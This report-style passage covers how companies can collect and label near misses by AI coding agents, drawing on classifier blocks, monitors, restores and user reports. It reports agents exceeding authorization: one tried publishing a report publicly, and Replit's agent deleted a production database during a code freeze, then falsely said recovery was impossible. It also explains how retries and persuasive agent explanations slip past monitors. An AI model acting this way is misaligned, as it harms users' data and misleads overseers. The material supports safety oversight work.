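Sandbox denials are harder to find, because the command starts and fails only when it tries to access a forbidden file or network address. The log would then show an accepted call that ended in an error, much like the entry for a misspelled file name. A reviewer can tell them apart only by searching the full error messages, which Claude Code also omits unless detailed logging is on. The reviewer should also check what the command did before it failed. For example, a script may delete the local copy of a file before the sandbox blocks its attempt to upload something.

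### How auto mode decides what to block

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and edits. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a mode that replaces most of these prompts with a classifier. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August.

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a call, block it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any program. Claude Code then allows most file reads and searches. It also allows most edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. An agent that overwrites a good file inside the project therefore triggers no block, and only a later revert would reveal the mistake.

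The classifier works in two stages. First, a language model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a single yes-or-no answer. If it flags the call, the model examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. The classifier blocks the call only if the second stage confirms the flag.

In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to allow an action, and the results because they might contain injected instructions. As a result, the classifier often lacks facts about the target of an action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name from a shared computing cluster, the classifier cannot tell whether the job is the user's, so it blocks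 the call. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts, such as whether a folder contains unsaved changes and whether a code repository is public.

The classifier thus blocks actions that only *might* be harmful and unauthorized, a lower standard than the one for a near miss. If the job did belong to the user, the classifier applied its policy correctly, but the event was not a near miss.

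Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions to measure how often it blocks harmless actions. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the calls, and both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorized. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these, and both stages together missed 17%, because the second stage releases a few dangerous calls that the first stage blocked, along with the harmless ones.

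If 17% means that the classifier missed 9 of the 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 9 is a guess, because no whole number of misses out of 52 gives the first stage's 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. This leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss. Anthropic also used these actions to choose between versions of the design, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is.

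In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, has also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. These are deliberately harsher than normal use, so the results can't be used to estimate the miss rate in normal use.

### What to record about each block

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. After the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and auto mode asked the user what to do next.

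The account shows that after its first route failed, the agent went wrong by choosing another that would have exposed the report to the public. But a reviewer would need more information to label the event and grade its severity.

| Field | What to record | What Anthropic published about the report |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The exact tool call and its arguments | An attempt to publish the report on a public site |
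| Authorization | The user's request, any limits she stated and the deployer's rules | The first destination was internal, but the request is missing |
| Target | What the action would have affected, and its state at that moment | Nothing about the report's contents |
| Reason for the block | The safeguard and the rule it applied | Auto mode, under the heading of a data leak |
| Agent's next step | Whether it retried, took a safer route or asked the user | Auto mode asked the user for next steps |
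| Final outcome | What happened to the target in the end | The user's decision is missing |
| Versions | The model, the product, the classifier and the rules in force | Nothing |

The right label for this block depends mostly on what the report contained. If it held customer data or unreleased code, this was a serious near miss, because deleting the page afterwards would not have removed other people's copies. If the company was about to publish the report anyway, the block was a false positive.

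A company can capture the exact tool call with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs when a certain event occurs. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the hook for denied calls receives the full input. Ordinary logs may contain less. Anthropic says the log in Cowork, its agent for work beyond coding, cuts off each argument after 512 characters, so the end of a long email could be missing.

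The recorded reason is usually only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". This helps a reviewer sort blocks by type but doesn't explain why the classifier concluded that the user hadn't authorized the action. Claude Code also denies a call, without naming a rule, when the classifier's check times out or returns an unreadable answer. The product's list of recent denials omits calls whose check gave no readable answer, but Anthropic notes that the hook also runs for denials without a verdict. A company that counts hook events would count these technical failures as dangerous actions unless it filters them out.

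Version numbers are necessary because the safeguard changes often. The default rules have grown with successive releases, one of which added a rule against requesting the credentials of the cloud machine the agent runs on. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and by November ran on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, though users can now choose another model. Each company can also list the servers and repositories it trusts. Claude Code might therefore block a command it allowed the day before, even though the agent has not changed. A copy of the complete rules in force, which Claude Code can print, is worth keeping with the version numbers.

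### Grouping retries into episodes

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. Claude often tries something else immediately, and the classifier may block that too. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

If the user then refuses a fourth attempt at the prompt, the log contains four rejections that belong to a single episode.

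The number of retries in the log depends partly on the product's design. In March, an automated run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. By November, Anthropic had changed Claude Code to let the run continue while still blocking the action. An agent that keeps retrying can now add many more blocks to the log, so the company's total could rise sharply even if its agents attempt no more dangerous actions than before.

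A reviewer can start grouping the entries by the identifier that Claude Code and Cowork attach to every event following from one user prompt. This is only a starting point, because one prompt can lead to several unrelated mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake after the user types "try again". The reviewer should put two blocks in the same episode if the agent was trying to achieve the same thing with the same target. The episode continues if the agent gives up on the public code-sharing site and tries to email the report to an outside address, but a new one begins if it turns to deleting old files.

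False blocks also come in groups. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about a company's systems. If nobody has listed an internal server as trusted, uploads to it may trigger blocks for weeks. Each blocked upload is a separate episode because the agent attempted a separate action, but a shared label for their cause saves reviewers from examining the same mistake repeatedly.

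Retries affect the miss rate too. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that tried the same dangerous action three times would get at least one attempt past it 43% of the time. The attempts are probably not independent, because the classifier will tend to treat similar commands alike, and Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds another path after a false block. Even so, the miss rate per tool call differs from the rate per episode, and a dataset should make clear which one it gives.

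### Refused prompts

A user who refuses an action at a permission prompt may know exactly what she asked for and what the target contains, so her refusal ought to be better evidence than a classifier's block. Claude Code logs whether she answered "No" or dismissed the prompt without answering, but not why. She may have spotted a dangerous command, or she may have preferred to run a harmless one herself. In automated runs, Claude Code also applies the user-refusal label when a call matches a deny rule in someone's personal settings, so some entries with that label don't involve a user at that moment.

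The larger problem is that people rarely refuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Each plan appears once and covers the whole task, while permission prompts can appear dozens of times a day and most are probably for harmless actions.

To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding tasks in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

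Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that it had allowed. Neither would have stopped 110 of the commands, about one in ten. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

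The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people at work may well be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default. Even if people at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

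Refusals would therefore make a small dataset, and few of them would concern dangerous actions. If one prompt in 1,000 proposes something dangerous and users refuse 13.6% of those, only 136 of the roughly 30,000 refusals from a million prompts would be of dangerous actions, which is fewer than one in 200. Users would approve the other 864 dangerous actions, which would look like ordinary approvals in the log.

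This also makes a user's approval of an action the classifier has just blocked weaker evidence if she approves nearly everything. She gives better evidence by restating the request in her own words and naming the branch or file that the agent is about to delete.

### User interruptions

A user can also stop an agent while it is working. The log then shows when she stopped it and what it was doing, but her reason may appear only in her next message, if she gives one. The interrupted command may already have partly run.

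Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often users interrupted Claude Code during a turn, the stretch of work from when Claude starts to when it stops. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude run without approval more often, so they may be interrupting actions that newer users would have refused when asked for approval.

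Anthropic then had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). None of these categories is about preventing harm, but some corrections may have prevented it, and harm prevention may be a smaller category among the third or so of interruptions that the published list leaves out. The researchers could not check Claude's sorting against the conversations because privacy rules kept them from reading them.

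An interruption count therefore can't be used as a near-miss count, but interruptions can help reviewers decide where to look. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls from customers' own software, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company could review only the interruptions that came during or just before such a call.

### Reviewing logs afterwards

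Someone who reads the logs later can also find actions that no safeguard stopped, as Anthropic did with the visa applications and the false police tip. They also know what happened afterwards, and that information can't be available to a safeguard when it blocks an action.

OpenAI uses a language model to review the sessions of its internal coding agents. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the model reads each session within 30 minutes after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. The model gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity level and sends them to human investigators. The system covers more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic.

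OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. The number of real near misses among them is unknown, so the alert rate can't be used as a near-miss rate until someone removes the tests and labels the remaining alerts.

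OpenAI also compared the alerts with the cases that employees had reported separately. The monitor had flagged all of them, along with others that nobody had reported. This check is useful because the reports don't depend on the monitor, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of reports, which Tarre does not give. If employees had reported 5 cases, the result would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 45%. With 30 cases, the upper limit would be about 10%. Both limits apply only to the kinds of misbehavior that employees notice. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary use.

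Reading every session afterwards reduces employees' privacy, since the monitor processes their whole conversations. OpenAI limits this by showing people only the sessions that the monitor flags as problematic. Its investigators therefore can't learn what the monitor missed unless they also read some of the sessions it didn't flag.

### How many blocks are real near misses

Classifier blocks are likely to be a company's largest source of candidates, but most of them may be false because dangerous actions are so rare. The table shows the expected results for 1,000,000 tool calls that reach the classifier, using Anthropic's rates from March, a 0.4% chance of blocking a harmless call and a 17% chance of missing a dangerous one. The number of dangerous calls can't be determined from these rates, so the table includes results for two assumed values.

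| | If 100 calls are dangerous | If 1,000 calls are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 83 | 830 |
| Misses | 17 | 170 |
| False blocks | about 4,000 | about 4,000 |
| Precision (correct blocks as a share of all blocks) | about 2% | about 17% |

If 100 of the million calls were dangerous, a reviewer would have to read about 50 blocks to find one real near miss. For half of all blocks to be real near misses, about 4,800 of the calls, or one in 210, would have to be dangerous.

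Uncertainty about the miss rate barely affects precision. If the true miss rate were 9% or 30% instead of 17%, precision in the first column would be 2.2% or 1.7%. The false-block rate matters far more, because it applies to almost all calls. If it doubled to 0.8%, precision would fall to about 1%. A company with unusual internal systems could easily see a higher false-block rate than Anthropic's own employees did, at least until it configures the classifier with the systems it trusts.

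The same arithmetic applies to a claim about Gusto, an Anthropic customer that makes software for small businesses. According to Vorwerck, a Gusto team found a denial by auto mode in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work".

If each classified call has a 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one false block in a session of *n* calls is 1 − 0.996ⁿ, which reaches 10% at about 26 calls. If Gusto's sessions typically contained that many classified calls, false blocks would produce its figure even if the agents never attempted anything dangerous. That is a modest number for a coding agent. BeyondTrust's research found nearly ten commands per prompt, so a session with three prompts could come close, although some of those commands would skip the classifier.

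The calculation assumes that Gusto's false-block rate matches the one Anthropic measured on its own staff in March, that all sessions are the same length and that blocks are independent. If false blocks came in pairs because Claude retried, sessions would need about 53 classified calls to reach 10%. Uneven session lengths would also raise the average number of calls needed, while a higher false-block rate at Gusto would lower it.

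Gusto's blocks may still have been correct. One of its engineers told Vorwerck that when the classifier stopped him, the agent had drifted from his request and the block made sense. But a classifier could have a 10% denial rate whether or not it catches any real dangers. Reading 100 of the denials would help much more than counting them all in determining whether the blocks were correct.

### Choosing which events to review

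A company with too many blocks to read can review a random sample of episodes. If 10 of 500 sampled episodes are near misses, precision is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. That is enough to show that most blocks are false alarms, but ten near misses are too few to learn much about their causes.

The company can find more near misses by sampling some groups more heavily. It might read all 400 episodes in which the agent tried to delete data or send it outside the company, and one in ten of the remaining 3,600. To estimate the total, it multiplies the number of near misses found in the second group by ten and adds the number from the first. If it skips the multiplication, its results will exaggerate the share of blocks that involve deletion or data leaks.

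Misses are much harder to find because they are among the calls that the classifier allowed. In the example with 100 dangerous calls per million, a random sample of 10,000 allowed calls would most likely contain none of the 17 misses. The classifier's first stage can narrow the search. At Anthropic's rates, it would flag about 85,000 harmless calls, and the second stage would release about 81,000 of them along with roughly 10 dangerous ones. About one in 8,000 of these released calls would be dangerous, compared with one in 140,000 of the calls that the first stage never flagged. A vendor should store the verdict of each stage, because the final decision alone doesn't show which allowed calls the first stage had flagged.

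At one in 8,000, misses are still too rare for people to find by reading released calls at random. A second model could rank the calls by likely severity, and reviewers could start at the top. This would find some misses but would not measure the miss rate, since the second model would rank others too low.

### Labelling without knowing the verdict

A reviewer who knows that the classifier blocked an action may be inclined to agree with it. To avoid this, the company can end each transcript just after the proposed tool call, so that the reviewer doesn't know whether the call ran. It should also mix in some allowed calls, or the reviewer will know that every call was blocked.

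The reviewer decides what the action would probably have done and whether the user had authorized it, then receives the rest of the transcript and can correct the label if later events reveal new facts. It is sensible to withhold the agent's own explanations until this second step, because people may be as easily persuaded by them as a classifier. Anthropic found that its classifier performed worse on the 52 real actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results, and suspected that this was partly because of how the agent presented its actions.

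Two reviewers should label each episode separately, and a third can settle their disagreements. A simple agreement rate would be misleading. If 2% of blocks are near misses and two reviewers each picked 2% at random, they would still agree on 96% of blocks, nearly all of them labelled false blocks. A more informative measure is the share of episodes that both reviewers called near misses, out of those that at least one did. If that share is low, the definition of a near miss needs revising before anyone uses the labels.

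Reviewers then grade the severity of the likely harm. When comparing flagged sessions, Anthropic had a model grade severity from 0 to 10. A 0 meant a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Examples like these help different reviewers grade consistently.

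But the scale combines the size of the harm with its reversibility. That makes it hard to grade an hour-long outage for every customer or the permanent loss of one employee's notes, so a near-miss dataset should grade size and reversibility separately. Anthropic's second scale, which measures how explicitly the user had asked for the action, is also worth copying. It distinguishes an agent that misread a vague request from one that ignored a clear limit, and those failures need different remedies.

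Some episodes will remain undetermined because the target no longer exists or the user's intention is unclear. The company should publish how many there are instead of dropping them. If a review of 500 blocks finds 10 near misses, 440 false blocks and 50 undetermined cases, precision could be anywhere from 2% to 12%, before allowing for sampling error.

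## Collecting restores, reverts and cancelled sends

When no safeguard stops a harmful action, someone may still undo it in time. A programmer might restore earlier files, an administrator might recover a database, or a clerk might cancel an email before it goes out. Records of these reversals can reveal mistakes that no classifier examined. For example, Claude Code's auto mode allows most edits inside a project folder without classifier review. But people also undo work that was harmless but disappointing, and both kinds of reversal can look the same in a log.

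### Where reversals leave a record

| Reversal | Who has the record | What it can show | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint restore | The agent product, sometimes only on the user's computer | The prompt or step the user went back to | The reason, and any effects outside the saved files |
| Version-control revert | The code repository | The change and who undid it | Whether an agent made the change |
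| Database or backup recovery | The database host | The moment whose data came back | The command that did the damage |
| Restored deleted file | The storage service | The file and the account that restored it | Whether the user had wanted the file gone |
| Cancelled send | The mail service | The message and the time of the cancellation | The user's instruction to the agent |
| Cancelled order or payment | The seller or payment company | The amount and how far the order had progressed | Whether the agent or the user chose the item |

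Git, the most common version-control system, offers several ways to undo a change, and they leave different records. The revert command adds a commit (a saved set of changes) that by default names the commit it undoes. A hard reset moves the project back to an earlier commit and leaves a trace only in a log on that computer. If a user discards changes before committing them, Git may keep no record. A company that searches its shared repository for reverts will therefore tend to miss mistakes that users caught within minutes.

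The restore point a user chooses for a database can help show when the agent made its mistake. Replit, a platform where people build apps by instructing an agent, keeps a continuous history of each app's production database, which holds the live data. Users can restore the database to any second in that history, which covers seven days by default. They will normally pick a moment just before the damage, so a reviewer can start with the agent's tool calls in the minutes after that moment.

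### What checkpoints leave out

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, the checkpoint covers only edits that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, so restoring it doesn't bring back a folder that Claude deleted with a shell command. Checkpoints also usually leave out edits by subagents (agents that take over part of a task) and changes made by the user or another session. A restore skips linked files, which are entries that share or point to a file elsewhere. Claude Code reports how many files it skipped but names them only in a debug log that the user must have switched on beforehand.

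Other coding tools have similar gaps. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that users of the code editor VS Code can keep or undo each of an agent's edits, but the list of edits omits changes made by terminal commands and scripts. In Tabnine's command-line agent, shell commands don't trigger checkpoints, and the agent creates none in the mode that runs tools without asking for approval. Salesforce's Agentforce coding agent does make a checkpoint after every tool use, including commands. But it tracks the changes in a hidden Git repository, so a restore presumably can't undo an email or a change in an outside service.

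These gaps bias any dataset built from restores. Shell commands can delete whole folders and alter other systems, but checkpoints in three of these four products can't reverse them. Restores will therefore mostly concern ordinary file edits, and Tabnine's users can't restore anything from sessions in which nobody approved the actions first. If agents began to use shell commands more often, the number of restores could fall while their mistakes became more dangerous.

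The saved files may also be deleted before a reviewer looks at them. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Tabnine clears old checkpoints whenever a new session starts. Cursor, another coding tool, stored its checkpoints on the user's own computer as of July 2025, so the company might know that a restore took place without having the files.

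A restore can destroy evidence because it replaces the state the agent left behind. In the agent that Obvious makes for documents and data, a restore removes anything created after the chosen checkpoint. A product could avoid this loss by saving a list of the differences just before each restore. The names of deleted files, the number of changed lines and a note of any overwritten settings would often be enough for a first review, and they take much less space than a full copy.

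### Most restores may have nothing to do with harm

Anthropic recommends checkpoints for trying alternatives, refining features and recovering from mistakes, by which it means bugs and broken functions. Many bugs would never have harmed anyone. Replit suggests that users might restore a database because they decided against a direction they had explored for their app. GitHub (2025) introduced checkpoints in VS Code along with a way to edit earlier requests "for fine-tuning".

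A user may restore code without thinking of it as a restore. Corin (2025), in *Find the Groove*, describes how Cursor returns the code to its earlier state when a user edits a previous message.

Most restores probably reflect dissatisfaction or experimentation, but the documentation for Claude Code and Replit doesn't cover how often users restore or why, so a company has to find out from its own records.

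To label a restore, a reviewer must first find the action it undid. Anthropic shows developers building their own agents how to store each checkpoint's identifier with other details, which could include the identifiers of the tool calls that followed. Tabnine links a restore directly to the original tool call by proposing that call again. A Claude Code checkpoint covers everything that followed a prompt, so restoring it may undo many good edits along with a bad one. If a user restores three checkpoints to find the right one, all three restores belong to the same episode.

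The link can also show that no agent was at fault. Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* that his unsaved work had vanished during an agent session. Cursor replied that an apparent bug in the editor's own operations had caused the loss, and explained how to recover the changes.

The next thing to record is the delay between the harmful action and its reversal. The age of the checkpoint is a poor substitute, since a user may go back to a state from last week to undo something that happened a minute ago. If an agent empties a customer table and the user restores it within ten seconds, probably nobody has noticed. If the restore takes three days, staff may have turned customers away. The delay doesn't show whether the action was harmful, because people also discard harmless but ugly code within seconds.

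The reviewer then lists the shell commands, messages, payments and software releases between the checkpoint and the restore to check whether anything outside the restored state had changed. If a script emailed 40 customers before the user restored the code, the customers still have the emails.

The product can also prompt the user to give a reason with a single click. The prompt should appear after the restore, so that it doesn't slow down an urgent recovery, and the user should be able to skip it.

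| Reason offered | What it suggests | How many to review |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed or deleted something it shouldn't have | A possible near miss or accident | All |
| The result doesn't work | Usually a bug, occasionally lost data | A large sample |
| I want to try something else | Probably a change of mind | A small sample |
| I restored the wrong version earlier | A second step in an existing episode | None separately |
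| No answer | Unknown | A large sample |

These answers help a company decide which restores to read, but they can't replace the review, since users don't always notice everything the agent changed. Users may also be more willing to answer after a scare than after deciding they wanted a different button color, so the answers alone could exaggerate the share of restores that were due to mishaps.

### From a sample to a total

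Suppose a vendor recorded 1,000 restores last month. It draws 200 at random, and reviewers who don't know the users' stated reasons find that 14 of the 200 undid a mishap, meaning an unauthorized action that had caused harm or probably would have. That is 7%, so about 70 of the 1,000 restores undid mishaps. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 42 to 114. Adjusting for the fact that the sample covers a fifth of all the restores narrows it slightly, to between 44 and 109.

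If the vendor had published all 1,000 restores as near misses, it would have overstated the number of mishaps about fourteenfold. The 70 mishaps are not all near misses either. If 4 of the 14 mishaps in the sample were restored only after someone had suffered harm, those 4 were accidents and the other 10 were near misses. The estimate for the month is then about 50 near misses, with a range of roughly 27 to 90.

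As with blocks, undecided cases widen the range. If the reviewers couldn't settle another 20 of the 200 restores, the estimate could be from about 70 to about 170 mishaps. Saved lists of differences would probably reduce that uncertainty more than a larger sample would, because reviewers could use them to settle cases already in the sample.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without permission. On the ninth day, it deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. According to SaaStr, Replit used one database for both testing and live data at the time, so the agent could reach the live records while it worked on the app.

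When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent also rated the damage at 95 out of 100. Neither answer belongs in a dataset as fact, because a language model can write a plausible confession that doesn't reflect what caused its behavior, and the rating was presumably based on the data being permanently lost.

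The agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback could not restore it. A news report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his July 19 post that "the rollback did work". The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

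Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both accounts may describe the same rollback, since Lemkin used a feature Replit had built.

The remaining harm appears to have been small. Lemkin posted about the deletion on July 18 and about the recovery the next day, so he believed he had lost the data for up to about a day. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund, according to SFist (2025). In its account, SaaStr doesn't mention any customers losing service or say whether the restored database matched the old one exactly. A deletion reversed only after it has done harm counts as an accident, and this one was of low severity because the harm was lost time and distress.

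The false statement about recovery should have its own field. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an engineer's analysis of how people recover from agents' mistakes, attributes the data's survival to Lemkin ignoring the agent's advice. If he had believed it, he might have started again from nothing and let the old versions expire. A dataset that recorded only "database deleted, then restored" would omit the part of the case that came closest to permanent loss. Early labels also need correcting. The AI Incident Database still lists the event under a title that ends in "Loss of Production Data", even though the data was restored.

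### Full, partial and apparent reversals

A log entry marked "restored" doesn't show how much was recovered. In a full reversal, everything the action affected returns to its earlier state, later work is kept, and nobody outside has seen or relied on the changed state. Lemkin seems to have recovered all his records, although he had already lost time.

A partial reversal leaves something missing or changed. When a Replit user restores a production database, the data from the chosen moment replaces the live data. If an agent deletes some records at noon and the owner restores the 11:59 version at 3 p.m., the records return, but three hours of new customer orders disappear. The owner can then restore a version from before 11:59, but not one from after it.

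In an apparent reversal, the system reports success but the damage remains. Replit now keeps testing and live data apart, and rolling back to a checkpoint never affects the production database. If an agent with access to the live database deleted customer records, a user who clicked "rollback" would get the app's files back but not the records. The rollback also returns the agent's memory to its earlier state, so the agent might have no record of the deletion. To return code and live data to the same moment, the user has to restore the database, roll back the code and publish the app again. These steps belong to the same episode as the deletion.

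What a Replit rollback restores has also changed. In July 2025 it included database changes. By June 2026 it left the database alone unless the user ticked an extra option, and by November 2026 it always included the testing database. Rollback records from this period therefore cover three different operations, and each record should include the product version and which parts the user restored.

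### Reversibility classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes labelling an agent's action by how far someone could undo it if it succeeded. Exact restoration has three conditions: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper sorts actions into five classes by how far they meet these conditions.

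| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three conditions | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Buying a ticket that the seller will refund for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system |
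| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending confidential data to a customer |

The same tool can belong to different classes depending on its arguments and surroundings. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs with unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened them. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A reviewer who sees only "closed tab" in a log entry could not tell whether the user could have recovered her draft.

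Recording a reversibility class before each action would let reviewers check the class against any later attempt to reverse the action. If a company labels an action R1 and the restore then fails, either the label was wrong or a safeguard was missing. When an R1 label depends on a saved copy, the specification also requires the audit record to include a reference to that copy, which a reviewer could use to link the restore to the action it undid.

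The researchers' experiments show why the entry needs a field for later work. In eight tests, an agent's tool edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the original version. This erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions instead removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. Where both edits affected the same line, the merge method left the file as it was for a person to sort out. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created returned the database to its starting state but also deleted a row someone had added since. A check that only compares the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

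The labels are still drafts. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of them with help from AI. He rated 148, and only 75 of these ratings matched the draft. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, just one kept that label, and the rest moved to less reversible classes. The ratings differed partly because of how likely Sufi thought it was that an outsider had seen the change. Because he was the only reviewer and is one of the system's inventors, it is impossible to say how well independent reviewers would agree. Companies that adopt the classes would do well to record the answers to the three conditions too, so that someone can correct the class later.

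The class also does not replace a severity grade, since a misspelled greeting in an email to a customer is R4 but trivial. The agent's deletion of Lemkin's data could count as R1 if nobody outside had seen or used the empty database. It would be R3 if customers had lost service, because R3 includes effects on availability. The agent had described the deletion as R4.

### Cancelled sends, orders and payments

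Under the specification, an email meant for outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Cancelling it while the mail service still holds it is a full reversal, because nobody has received it. Cancelled sends could therefore provide evidence about actions that would have become irreversible moments later.

The window for cancelling a send is short, often less than a minute, and someone has to be watching when the agent sends the message. An agent that answers customers overnight will produce almost no cancellations, however many mistakes it makes. Cancelled sends will mostly reveal mistakes visible at a glance, such as a wrong name in the address line, because even an attentive user probably won't have time to notice a wrong figure on page six of an attachment.

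Many users cancel a send only to fix a typo. The next message the user sends is often the best evidence of why she cancelled. If the same text goes to the same people a minute later with one word corrected, the cancellation was almost certainly about the wording. If the new message goes to one customer instead of 300, or without the attachment, the first version was probably a near miss. A company can automate much of this comparison without keeping the text of either message, by storing the number of recipients, how many are outside the company and whether the attachments changed. If the user never sends a second version, a reviewer may have to ask her why she cancelled.

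The comparison is useful only if the company knows that an agent wrote the first message. If the agent uses an employee's mail account, as at the wholesaler, the company needs a message identifier shared with the agent product to know this. Giving the agent its own login would also work.

A request to recall an email after delivery belongs in a different category because the recipient may already have read it. A log entry marked "recalled" should count as an apparent reversal unless there is evidence that nobody opened the email.

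Orders and payments usually allow more time but are harder to undo completely. If an agent orders 500 chairs when the user asked for 50, and the user cancels before the supplier has done anything, the reversal is full. It is only partial if the supplier charges a fee or has already turned away another buyer. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund doesn't show that an action's other consequences are limited. People also cancel orders because they have found a lower price, so here too the next order helps explain the cancellation. A new order for 50 of the same chairs suggests that the agent got the quantity wrong, while an order for 500 from a cheaper shop suggests that the agent did what the user wanted.

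## Collecting reports from users

Users know things about an agent's mistakes that no log contains. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database and gave no warning about the price. It appeared to have completed the task, and the harm showed up only six months later, in a $2,400 bill for services that should have cost about $30.

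Users also know what they asked for. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts a case in which an agent made deletions the user had not approved. She believed the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarized its long conversation history. A reviewer with only the summary would not know she had given that instruction. Her explanation still needs checking, but it is plausible. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found 28 in which an instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model.

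Sometimes a user's report contradicts the log. In one issue that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, a developer was building a filter to keep offensive words out of usernames. Claude Code mistook the word list for offensive content and asked to change it. The developer chose "no", but the agent deleted the code anyway. A log of permission decisions would presumably show a refusal, so a reviewer could wrongly count the incident as a near miss.

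Agent products also don't record recoveries that users make by hand, such as copying a lost file from a colleague's laptop or retyping a deleted page. In 29% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, it required substantial effort, such as restoring from a backup.

### Where users report

Feedback sent from inside the product can provide the best evidence, because the software can attach the conversation, the tool calls and the version numbers. A thumbs-down button is not enough, since most negative ratings will probably be about poor answers. The form should let users select "the agent did something I hadn't allowed" and then ask whether anyone stopped or undid the action. It should also show users what the product will send and let them remove private material. However, the vendor controls these reports, and outsiders rarely see them. The employee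 reports that OpenAI compared with its monitor's alerts are an example.

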